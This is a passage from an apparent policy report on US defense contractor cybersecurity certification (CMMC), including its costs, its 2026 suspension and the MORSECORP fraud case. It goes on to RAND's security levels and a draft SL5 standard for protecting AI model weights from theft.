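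The Pentagon received about 750 comments. Many companies objected to the price of certification and to paying for the extra work before they knew whether they would win a contract. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry, and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents their interests within the government, raised similar concerns. The Pentagon began an internal review in March 2021 and paused the rollout that year.

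The interim rule had also required companies to post a self-assessed score in a Pentagon database, and that requirement stayed in force. The Pentagon could send its own assessors to check a score, but it rarely did. By October 2024 its assessment center had examined 357 organizations, including the largest contractors. That is fewer than one in 600 of the roughly 220,000 contractors and subcontractors the Pentagon counts.

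### Two rules instead of one

In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler program with three levels instead of five. It dropped the 20 extra practices, so every requirement above the basic level came from NIST. Companies with the least sensitive information could assess themselves, and a company with a few minor gaps could win a contract on condition that it closed them. The Pentagon also promised closer oversight of the assessors' ethics.

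The redesign required two new regulations, one to create the program and set out how assessments work, and another to change the Pentagon's contracting rules so that contracting officers could demand a certificate. This caused most of the remaining delay. The Pentagon proposed the program rule on December 26, 2023, more than two years after announcing the redesign, and finished it in October 2024. It proposed the contract rule in August 2024, and 97 people and organizations commented on it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The final contract rule came out on September 10, 2025, and took effect two months later. Companies could get certified voluntarily once the program rule took effect in December 2024, but the Pentagon had no standard clause to require certification until the contract rule was in force.

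Commenters on the program rule suggested cheaper ways to check compliance. Some wanted the Pentagon to assess only a sample of companies, or to make certificates last ten years instead of three. Others wanted large contractors to pay for their suppliers' assessments, or the government to do all the assessments itself.

The Pentagon rejected these proposals, replying that self-assessment plus a sample of government checks was essentially the existing system, which had not worked, and that it did not have the staff to assess everyone. It also refused to let companies get certified after winning a contract, because they would handle sensitive information from the first day. These are reasonable answers, but the third-party system they led to depends on a private market to supply enough assessors, and the Pentagon did not control that market.

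### The three levels

This table of the levels combines the program rule with GAO's description of how the Pentagon divides Level 2.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Level 1 | FCI | 15 | The company | Every year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | CUI that is not defense-related | 110 | The company | Every three years |
| Level 2, certified | Defense-related CUI, such as technical data with a military use | 110 | A private assessment firm (C3PAO) | Every three years |
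| Level 3 | CUI for critical programs or high-value assets | 110 plus 24 | A C3PAO for the 110, then the Pentagon for the 24 | Every three years |

Only Level 3 adds security requirements to those already in contracts. Among other things, a Level 3 company must:

- run a security operations center around the clock, although some staff can be on call
- have a team that it can deploy within 24 hours of a cyber incident
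- let only devices that it owns, provides or issues connect to its systems
- search its network for intruders who have got past other defenses
- hire or assign experts to try to break in at least once a year
- protect its systems if damaging information emerges about someone with access to CUI.

The last of these resembles continuous vetting, but the company itself must act on the information, and the requirement does not give it access to the government's record checks.

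At every level, a senior person called the "affirming official" must confirm each year that the company still complies, or the company's status lapses. The confirmation costs little, and a particular person has then vouched for the company's security, which could matter in a later fraud case.

The requirements also pass down the supply chain. If a contract requires Level 2 certification and the contractor sends CUI to a machine shop, the shop needs a Level 2 certificate too. A Level 3 contractor's suppliers normally need only Level 2. Contractors have no automated way to look up a supplier's status in the Pentagon's database, so they must ask the supplier. The Pentagon treats the combined scores as CUI because they could help an attacker choose targets, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether contractors' security is improving.

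### From scoping to certificate

Suppose the radar company from earlier sections wants a contract that involves unclassified engineering drawings, and the call for bids requires Level 2 certification. The company first has to decide which systems the assessment will cover. These are the systems that will process, store or transmit the drawings, and the equipment that protects those systems, such as a firewall. It must also identify machines it can't fully secure, such as test equipment. The assessment also covers any outside IT firm that handles the drawings, and any cloud provider that stores them has to meet the FedRAMP condition in DFARS 7012.

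The company can narrow the assessment by keeping the drawings in an "enclave", a separate part of the network that only a few employees can use. The assessors would then examine the enclave and its protections, but not the payroll system. This saves money and is probably good for security, since fewer people can reach the drawings.

A CMMC certificate covers a system, not a whole company. Each assessment gets a ten-character identifier, and a bidder lists the identifiers for the systems it plans to use. An AI lab could therefore earn a Level 3 certificate for a small enclave while keeping its model weights on a separate system outside the assessment.

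Next, the company hires a C3PAO from an online marketplace run by The Cyber AB, the private organization that authorizes these firms for the Pentagon. The C3PAO sends at least two certified assessors. The lead assessor needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

The C3PAO has already passed some of the checks that defense contractors face. Pentagon assessors must have examined the C3PAO's own network against the 110 requirements, and it must have passed a review of foreign ownership based on the same SF 328 form that companies file for a facility clearance. Its assessors need a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind the government has used for Secret clearances, although passing one does not give them a clearance. The rule does not bar foreign citizens from this work, and people who are ineligible for the investigation can pass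 an equivalent check that the Pentagon chooses. This might be a useful precedent for an AI lab with many foreign researchers, because it separates trustworthiness from eligibility for a clearance.

The assessors follow NIST's published procedures and mark each requirement as met or not met. A company that fails a requirement can usually present more evidence during the assessment or in the following ten business days. The company must keep all the evidence for six years. It also calculates a "hash" of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and the C3PAO records the hashes. A certified assessor from outside the team reviews the work before the C3PAO uploads the result. A company that disagrees with the result can appeal to the C3PAO and then to The Cyber AB.

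There are three possible outcomes:

1. If the company meets all 110 requirements, it gets a final certificate that lasts three years.
2. If it scores at least 88 out of 110 and meets certain critical requirements, it gets conditional status. It can win the contract, but it has 180 days to close the remaining gaps and pass a second assessment.
3. Otherwise it gets no certificate and can't win the contract.

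The radar company's earlier score of −13 would not have stopped it from bidding under the self-scoring system, but would leave it far short of conditional status.

If a company with conditional status misses the 180-day deadline, its status expires. The Pentagon can then use the normal remedies for a broken contract, and the company can't use the assessed system for new contracts at that CMMC level until it earns a new status. The three-year period runs from the date of the conditional status, so a company gains no extra time by finishing late. The Pentagon can also send its own assessors to any certified company, and their findings override the C3PAO's.

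The weakest point may be the time between assessments. The proposed contract rule would have required companies to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about any "lapses in information security" or change in their CMMC status. Companies complained that they could not tell what counted as a lapse, and the Pentagon removed the requirement, reasoning that DFARS 7012 already made companies report cyber incidents and that the yearly affirmation would cover the rest. But switching off multi-factor authentication does not count as an incident unless someone exploits it. A company that let its security slip a month after an affirmation might have nothing to report under the CMMC clause for another eleven months.

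### The cost estimates

GAO gives the Pentagon's estimated cost of an assessment as $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. The Department of Defense's detailed figures are:

| Assessment | Larger company | Small company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Level 1, each year | $4,042 | $5,977 |
| Level 2, self-assessed, over three years | $48,827 | $37,196 |
| Level 2, certified, over three years | $117,768 | $104,670 |
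| Level 3, assessment only, over three years | $44,445 | $12,802 |

The lower figure in GAO's range covers one year, while the higher one includes a certification and three yearly affirmations. The Pentagon's Level 1 estimate is higher for small companies because it assumes they will hire an outside IT provider at about $260 an hour, while larger companies will use their own staff.

Much of the cost of certification is preparation. The Pentagon expects the C3PAO to charge a small company $31,234 for 120 hours of work. The company would spend more, about $45,800, on its own IT provider's help with preparing for the assessment, sitting through it and reporting the results. Most of the remaining cost is a director's time.

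These estimates assume that a company passes the first time, at least conditionally. For Levels 1 and 2, they also leave out the cost of meeting the security requirements. The Pentagon argues that contractors should already have paid for this, because their contracts had required it for years. That is reasonable accounting, since CMMC did not create those costs. But a company that had never introduced multi-factor authentication would still have to buy it, and the inspector general's audit suggests that such companies were common. They could spend more on meeting the requirements than the estimated $104,670.

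Level 3 adds 24 new requirements, and the Pentagon estimated the cost of meeting them. A larger company would spend $21.1 million to put them in place and $4.12 million a year to maintain them. A small company would spend $2.7 million and then $490,000 a year. The assessment is a tiny share of these costs. A company would also need a Level 2 certificate first. These sums would seriously burden a small parts maker but probably not a frontier AI lab, although the estimates are for typical defense contractors and not for a lab's huge computing clusters.

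### The planned phases and waivers

The Pentagon planned to introduce the program over three years, partly to give the private firms time to train assessors. After comments on the draft, it extended the first phase from six months to a year. The four phases were:

1. From November 10, 2025, contracts could require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.
2. From November 10, 2026, they could also require Level 2 certificates from a C3PAO.
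3. From November 10, 2027, they could also require Level 3.
4. From November 10, 2028, the program would apply to all contracts in which a company handles FCI or CUI on its own systems, apart from contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items.

The July 2026 suspension halted the rollout in the first phase, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*.

Program managers had some discretion during the first three phases. In its cost model, the Pentagon assumed 673 certifications of larger companies and 1,926 of small ones for the second year. By the fourth year, it expected 4,452 certifications of larger companies alone.

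Senior acquisition officials can also waive an assessment requirement for one purchase or a class of purchases. A program manager can ask for a waiver if market research suggests the requirement would leave too few bidders or delay something the military urgently needs. A waiver removes only the assessment, so the company must still protect the information. Under a January 2025 memo, officials should not grant waivers for work that cleared defense contractors must perform.

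Pentagon officials told GAO that waivers would let them manage problems such as a shortage of assessors, but GAO was not persuaded. Waivers do not produce more assessors, and frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of verifying what companies say about themselves. The exception for cleared contractors creates another problem, because their suppliers would still need certificates even if nobody was available to assess them.

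### Fraud law as a substitute for inspection

While the Pentagon rewrote CMMC, the Justice Department began using an older law, the False Claims Act, against contractors that misrepresented their security. The Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal funds. A contractor may be making such a claim if it asks for payment while hiding that it hasn't met the contract's security terms.

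In October 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to bring these cases. The Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* describes the targets as contractors and grant recipients that knowingly supply deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresent their own security practices, or fail to monitor and report incidents as required. Monaco argued that companies had kept quiet about breaches because they thought that was safer.

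The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered, and it protects whistleblowers from retaliation. This suits cybersecurity because the employees who run a company's network know whether its posted score is true, while the Pentagon would have to send a team to find out.

### MORSECORP

The most revealing case about self-reported scores involved MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. The company admitted the main facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, so they do not depend only on the government's account.

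MORSECORP's contracts required it to implement all of NIST SP 800-171, but it did not fully do so between January 2018 and February 2023. Without some of the missing controls, an attacker could seriously damage the network or steal defense information. For more than four years, MORSECORP used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the FedRAMP Moderate standard or an equivalent. It also lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021.

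The history of its score was as follows:

- In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110.
- In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142.
- In January 2023, its head of security sued under the False Claims Act.
- Around March 2023, the government served the company with a subpoena about its cybersecurity.
- In June 2023, it finally corrected its score.

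A company with a score of 104 has lost six points, while one with a score of −142 has lost 252 of a possible 313, about twice as many as the radar company in the earlier example. The consultant reported 18 months after MORSECORP posted its score, so the two figures describe different times. But the company admitted that it lacked some controls throughout that period, and a few disputed requirements cannot explain a difference of 246 points.

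*Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, identifies the whistleblower as MORSECORP's head of security and facility security officer. Companies with a facility clearance must have a facility security officer, so MORSECORP was presumably cleared to hold classified information while its unclassified network was in this state. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement.

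*For Better or MORSE*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defense contractor's failure to reevaluate and promptly update its score. Companies therefore have good reason to correct an inaccurate score as soon as they learn of it. Some may also become reluctant to hire a consultant who might find problems, although the act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Reporting a low score honestly is safer than overstating it, but the company must still meet the requirements in its contract.

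The case shows that a contractor could report a nearly perfect score while missing most of the points, and that the Pentagon's database would not reveal the discrepancy. It does not show how common this was, because the lawsuit depended on one well-placed employee who was willing to sue. Companies where nobody came forward may have been better, worse or about the same. Fraud suits are also slow. More than four years passed between the false score and the settlement, and for much of that time the company had contracts that required it to protect defense information. A C3PAO that examined the same network before the award should have found gaps this large within days.

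The case also provides no evidence of whether anyone stole data from MORSECORP. The facts the company admitted do not include a break-in, and the government did not need to prove one, because the false claim was about what the company had promised to do. The size of the payment doesn't settle the question either, since a company with poor security and no thefts can owe as much as one that had all its data stolen.

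The False Claims Act would apply to an AI lab only where federal money is involved. A lab that misstated the security of a network used for a Pentagon contract could face the same kind of suit as MORSECORP. If it exaggerated the protection of its model weights in a public safety policy, the act would probably not apply unless a government contract or grant included the same promise. Where the act did not apply, an employee could still disclose the exaggeration but would have no claim under it to a share of any penalty.

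## The CMMC rollout and its suspension, November 2025 to December 2026

CMMC entered Pentagon contracts on November 10, 2025, starting with self-assessments. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, which would have introduced mandatory C3PAO assessments four months later. These independent checks, which officials had been planning since 2019, therefore never became a normal condition of winning defense work.

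The program had four separate problems: high costs for each company, a large number of companies to cover, too few assessors, and frequent rule changes. An AI lab would not face all of them.

### Too few assessors

By December 2025, The Cyber AB, the private body that runs the assessment market, had authorized 92 C3PAOs, according to GAO. Another 14 firms had passed the Pentagon's check of their own networks and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for the check. Of the 633 certified assessors, 290 had qualified to lead a team. GAO gives no count of certificates issued.

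The 92 authorized C3PAOs were far too few for the full program. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, estimates that about 80,000 companies would need an assessment. A certificate lasts three years, so the C3PAOs would eventually have to do about 26,700 assessments a year. That is about 290 per firm, or more than one every working day. Authorizing all 28 firms in the queue would only lower this to about 220.

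Counting hours gives a less extreme answer. The Pentagon expects a C3PAO to spend 120 hours on a small company. At that rate, 26,700 assessments a year would take 3.2 million hours, which is full-time work for about 1,600 people, or two and a half times the number of certified assessors. Larger companies would presumably take longer. Another 1,339 "certified professionals" could help, but a certified assessor has to make every final decision. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts wanted thousands of assessors instead of around 100. The figure of 100 must refer to firms, since there were already several hundred individual assessors.

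But the Pentagon had not planned to reach that volume immediately. Its cost model assumed 2,599 certifications in the second year, or 28 per C3PAO. That is about one every two weeks, which the existing firms could probably have managed. However, a bidder would need its certificate by the time of the award, so companies that hoped to compete for work involving CUI had good reason to get certified early. DefenseScoop reports that contractors had been hurrying to get assessments before November.

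In March 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials replied that such risks were outside their control and that they had not known they needed to document them. But the shortage was partly within the Pentagon's control, because the Pentagon itself has to check each new C3PAO. The Cyber AB was also still handing over the training and certification of assessors to ISACA, a professional association, and did not expect to finish until April 2026. The Pentagon agreed that it should plan for outside risks. Four months later, it gave the shortage as one of its reasons for suspending Phase 2.

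The Pentagon's acquisition staff, who set the CMMC level for each contract, were not ready either. The CMMC program office thought it would be useful for 70 percent of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory online course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, seven months after the voluntary course opened, 267 people had finished it.

### What the suspension stopped

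Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, announced the suspension and each issued a memorandum. Davies's memorandum created a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the whole program. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), Duffey used his to tell contracting staff to remove requirements for C3PAO certification and for Level 3 from calls for bids, and from existing contracts at the next option or modification.

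Most of the underlying duties, including DFARS 7012 and the self-assessments, remained enforceable, so the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised contractors not to "stand down". McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) explains that the Pentagon will also examine some companies itself.

Level 3 is different because its 24 extra requirements were new. With Level 3 gone from contracts, CMMC no longer requires companies with the most sensitive CUI to search their networks for hidden intruders or to have experts try to break in. The immediate loss is probably small, because Level 3 was not due to become common until November 2027. But Level 3 was the only part of CMMC aimed at skilled, well-funded attackers, whom AI labs have most reason to fear.

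### The argument about cost

Davies blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses, and cited recent reports from the Small Business Administration. Duffey argued that cybersecurity rules had kept startups and small manufacturers out of defense work just when the military needed them. Lopez (2026) quotes both in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, the Pentagon's account of the decision. The suspension also fit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's campaign to buy weapons faster.

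SC Media reports that government research suggested Phase 2, which had not yet begun, would drive many businesses out of the defense industry. It also gives an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. That total does not separate the cost of the outside assessment from the cost of the security itself, and the suspension affects only the assessment cost.

The Pentagon earlier estimated that a small company would spend $104,670 over three years on Level 2 certification, or $37,196 if it assessed itself. Dropping the C3PAO would therefore save it roughly $67,500, or $22,500 a year, but it would still have to pay for the required security measures.

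So the relief is modest for companies that already comply and much greater for noncompliant companies that were about to be found out, which are the kind the Pentagon created CMMC to catch.

PreVeil's figures suggest that preparing the documents costs more than the assessment. It estimates that a C3PAO charges $30,000 to $50,000, while consultants have historically charged $40,000 to $70,000 for the documents. Together these come to $70,000 to $120,000, consistent with the Pentagon's estimate. PreVeil sells AI-prepared documentation for $3,500 a year, so it has a reason to make consultants look expensive. But if documents are the larger expense, ending outside assessments leaves much of the cost in place, because a company that assesses itself still needs a system security plan.

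The government could also reduce the cost of the security. GAO describes two pilot programs that would give small companies access to secure computing environments, so that each company would not have to build its own. One had 75 participants in July 2025. Project Spectrum, the Pentagon's free advice service for small and medium-sized companies, had 21,535 registrants. The National Security Agency also offers free services, including automated attempts to break into a company's network. Its services had about 1,600 participants in total, in an industry of roughly 200,000 companies.

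### Back to self-assessment

During the suspension, the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks. Officials rejected much the same arrangement in 2024 because it had not worked. The cost of certification may have been a bigger problem than they expected, but cases like MORSECORP's are still evidence against self-assessment.

CMMC's yearly affirmations give self-assessment more weight than it had when MORSECORP posted its score. *CMMC Updates*, from the North Carolina business center NCMBC, points out that a signed affirmation is a representation to the government, so enforcement now depends more heavily on its accuracy. However, someone has to discover that an affirmation is false before the government can act on it, and the Pentagon's assessors have checked few companies.

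The Cyber AB defended outside assessment in its reply to the Pentagon's request for comments. It called the program's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy" and argued for reducing costs and friction without weakening security. It would lose much of its purpose if C3PAO assessments ended, so its concessions are more informative than its support. It wants to reduce duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements, which suggests that companies' complaints about the process have some basis.

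In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, former Pentagon chief information officer Arrington (2026) also opposed loosening the standard. According to the compliance vendor Secureframe (2026), the contractors' association PSC wanted the Pentagon to run the program better without weakening the rules.

PreVeil proposed a compromise. Small companies would assess themselves, but they would have to keep evidence that an auditor could examine and would face real penalties for false statements. Larger companies would still need a C3PAO. If about three-quarters of the 80,000 companies are small, as in the defense industry generally, this would cut the workload from 290 assessments a year per C3PAO to about 72. PreVeil would benefit, since its customers are small companies that would need to produce the evidence. The proposal would also weaken security, because a machine shop may hold the same drawings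 as the large contractor it supplies, and a thief can take them from either.

Other groups welcomed the pause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, argued that the shortage of C3PAOs was driving up the price of certification. Universities that do defense research must also follow the rules, and EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

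Davies said in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses are not a representative sample of the industry, because companies that disliked the cost had the strongest reason to write, and some of the other respondents earn their living from compliance.

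### Unclear markings and changing rules

Estimates of how many companies need a certificate are uncertain, partly because the Pentagon has not reliably tracked who holds CUI. Seven years after the inspector general's audit, contractors were still complaining about inconsistent marking. Secureframe reports that, according to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, uncertainty about CUI was the concern businesses raised most often.

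If an office marks harmless drawings as CUI, a shop that makes ordinary brackets may have to pay for security it doesn't need, and would take up an assessor's time under Phase 2. Sensitive drawings that an office fails to mark may go to a company that doesn't know to protect them. Better marking could therefore save money and reduce the demand for assessors without weakening any of the 110 requirements. The government is responsible for much of that work, so suspending C3PAO assessments doesn't improve marking.

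The rules have also kept changing since the five-level version. The bodies responsible for training assessors told GAO that if the Pentagon switches to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, they may need up to a year after the new rules are final to update their courses and exams. Some companies had already paid for an early certificate when the deadline was dropped. Davies assured them that "every dollar spent on security is a wise dollar spent." That may be true of money spent on a better firewall, but it is less clearly true of a C3PAO's assessment fee.

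In September, Davies also said that CMMC should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. The criticism is fair, but Level 2 self-assessments also happen only every three years, so replacing the C3PAO with the company's own staff would not solve the problem.

These four problems would be quite different at frontier AI labs. There are only a few such labs, so the government could examine them with a small team of its own instead of thousands of private assessors. A fee of around $100,000 would hardly matter to them, although the security itself could cost far more. They could easily identify their model weights as something to protect, but defining sensitive know-how might be as hard for them as recognizing CUI is for contractors.

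Changing rules could be a bigger problem for labs than for makers of aircraft parts. A lab may rebuild its training systems several times in the time the Pentagon takes to revise a regulation. Congress has nonetheless tied a planned AI security framework to CMMC, so delays in one could hold up the other.

### The task force

The task force first met in mid-July. It included leaders from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name the members or say how many there were, but she committed to publishing their report.

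Its instructions leaned toward less third-party assessment and more self-attestation. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* lists "evaluating alternatives to third-party compliance structures" among the objectives, along with faster delivery and lower barriers for small companies. The SBA Office of Advocacy notes that the request for comments also invited ideas for "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities". The Pentagon could have asked whether companies assess themselves honestly before asking how to make greater use of self-attestation.

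Some of its other questions were better. It asked companies which security controls had reduced their risk the most, and which cost the most for the least improvement. It also asked whether self-assessments had changed how they handled security or were only for compliance. The answers will be impressions, not measurements, and a company may dislike a control simply because it is expensive. Still, the requirements' scores reflect NIST and Pentagon judgments about what matters, and a thousand companies' experience with the 110 requirements could help anyone deciding which ones to borrow for an AI lab.

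The report was due in mid-September. According to Secureframe, Davies gave no new date at that point but said the review would not become a six-to-twelve-month study. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-running problems. The Pentagon can suspend a phase by memorandum, but changing the levels or replacing the C3PAOs would probably require amending the two regulations behind CMMC. The last redesign took four years from its announcement to its first contracts.

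## Security levels written for AI labs, 2024 to 2026

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in May 2024, defines five security levels for AI labs, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the security a lab would need against one class of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The Pentagon's rules instead list the protections that each type of information needs. Anthropic and others now use RAND's levels to discuss how well labs guard their models.

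### How RAND built the levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists and people who study insider threats. The team also searched for evidence of past attacks.

"Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 "attack vectors", techniques that could help someone steal model weights. The report includes a technique if the team found a real case of it working, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for real uses that had stayed secret.

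| Group | Techniques | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw that the lab has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a security product |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
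| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment the lab buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting a spy hired |

Experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique in a single operation, usually against a technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on a minority of the techniques, and the final scores are a rough summary of opinion, not a calculated average. Eight techniques looked infeasible for amateurs and criminals but feasible for states, so a lab that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

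This table gives the attackers that each level is meant to stop, with the upper limits of their resources.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---:|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
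| SL4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

A top cyber power can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type operations. An insider has far less money than a criminal group but already has access to the lab's systems. RAND grouped insiders with criminal groups because defending against either costs about the same.

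### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. SL2 applies the basics throughout the company and adds outside security reviews, hardware security keys and a rule that weights must stay on servers, not laptops. The experts largely agreed on these two levels. But SL2 has a serious gap because it does not account for employees who might steal the model.

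At SL3, a lab has to plan for an employee who might steal the model weights. It keeps the weights in a few central places, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and strictly controls sensitive actions, for example by requiring more than one person's approval. It also runs an insider-threat program, plants decoys to expose intruders, and hires an elite outside team to try to break in. It must have two independent layers of security in case one fails.

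SL3 also includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and eventually the measures in CMMC Level 3. RAND therefore treats the Pentagon's strictest rules for unclassified networks as only part of what a lab needs to defend against criminals and insiders. The level meant for defending against the most capable states, SL5, is two levels higher.

At SL4, a lab can no longer rely on software alone at critical points. One safeguard is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. It relies on the difference in size between frontier models, which fill terabytes, and the answers users read, which are tiny. At 1 megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave. Some experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

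SL4 also requires "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running. A lab at this level bans unauthorized devices, vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity and has four independent layers of security.

SL5 requires eight layers of protection. The weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users, and anyone who enters the area is supervised. The protection must match what the government requires for Top Secret information and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). If an important system breaks, engineers may not be able to plug in an outside device to fix it, because security takes priority over keeping the service running.

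The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore expert estimates rather than test results. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

In 2024 RAND concluded that labs could not yet achieve SL5. Labs make money by serving customers over the internet, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A lab could isolate its spare copies of the weights, but the copies in use still had to be connected to serve customers.

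RAND recommended developing a new kind of hardware to deal with this. Companies already use tamper-resistant devices that apply a secret encryption key without revealing it. A similar device would run a model without releasing its weights. Labs would also have to rethink how they build data centers, and some of the work could take years. RAND expected labs to need help from the national security community. Experts from that community told the RAND team that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

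RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about data centers for running trained models. It concludes that companies could build them to SL5 now with proven technology. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses "data diodes", which let data travel in only one direction. But these data centers would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would be a poor fit for a research team that changes its code every day. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

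### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning RAND's top security level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and released in May. They work on the SL5 Task Force, whose participants include lab decision-makers, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but says they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

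The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. A lab cannot construct a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months, so the draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare. It leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls for federal systems. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording, adds guidance and fills in details the catalog leaves open. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands but lets each organization choose which ones. Under the overlay, labs should focus on commands that involve protected models or their encryption keys, and at least one of the two people must be in the most heavily vetted group of staff. Organizations that already use the catalog can easily see what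 SL5 would add.

The requirements cover five areas: networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains.

The network has no connection to the outside world. "Weight enclaves" within it hold the most sensitive models, and only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, though AI models can run experiments in confined areas elsewhere on the network. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, a question Thiergart and colleagues list as open.

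The draft's building rules adapt ICD 705, the standard for SCIFs, and require shielding against TEMPEST attacks. Entrances must have two interlocking doors to stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person, and two authorized people must always be present. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, accredits the room. A lab could therefore build something like a SCIF without a government sponsor, but no outsider would have to confirm that it met the standard.

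Under the machine requirements, AI chips should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer they are attached to or gets hold of the hardware. Current chips don't meet this standard. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and commercial chips' security generally isn't designed to withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers have to add the missing protections before a design goes to manufacturing, so labs need to ask for them years in advance.

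Every job at the lab gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86" modeled on the government's clearance form, and the lab also interviews those at the top two levels and their references. It screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above must also give notice of travel. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, but they aren't sure it is enough. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

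The supply chain rules cover training data as well as hardware. An attacker could plant material online that makes a model trained on it misbehave, so outside data has to stay in a separate area until it passes screening. But according to the draft, no existing screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

The draft is not binding. The task force's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors. The prototypes should give a better idea of how much the requirements would slow research.

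### Levels for know-how

RAND's 2024 security levels cover only model weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five matching levels for know-how, based partly on the views of 20 experts. They took 38 of their 44 attack vectors from RAND's framework, adapting some heavily, and added six. The new ones include drawing information out of researchers in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees.

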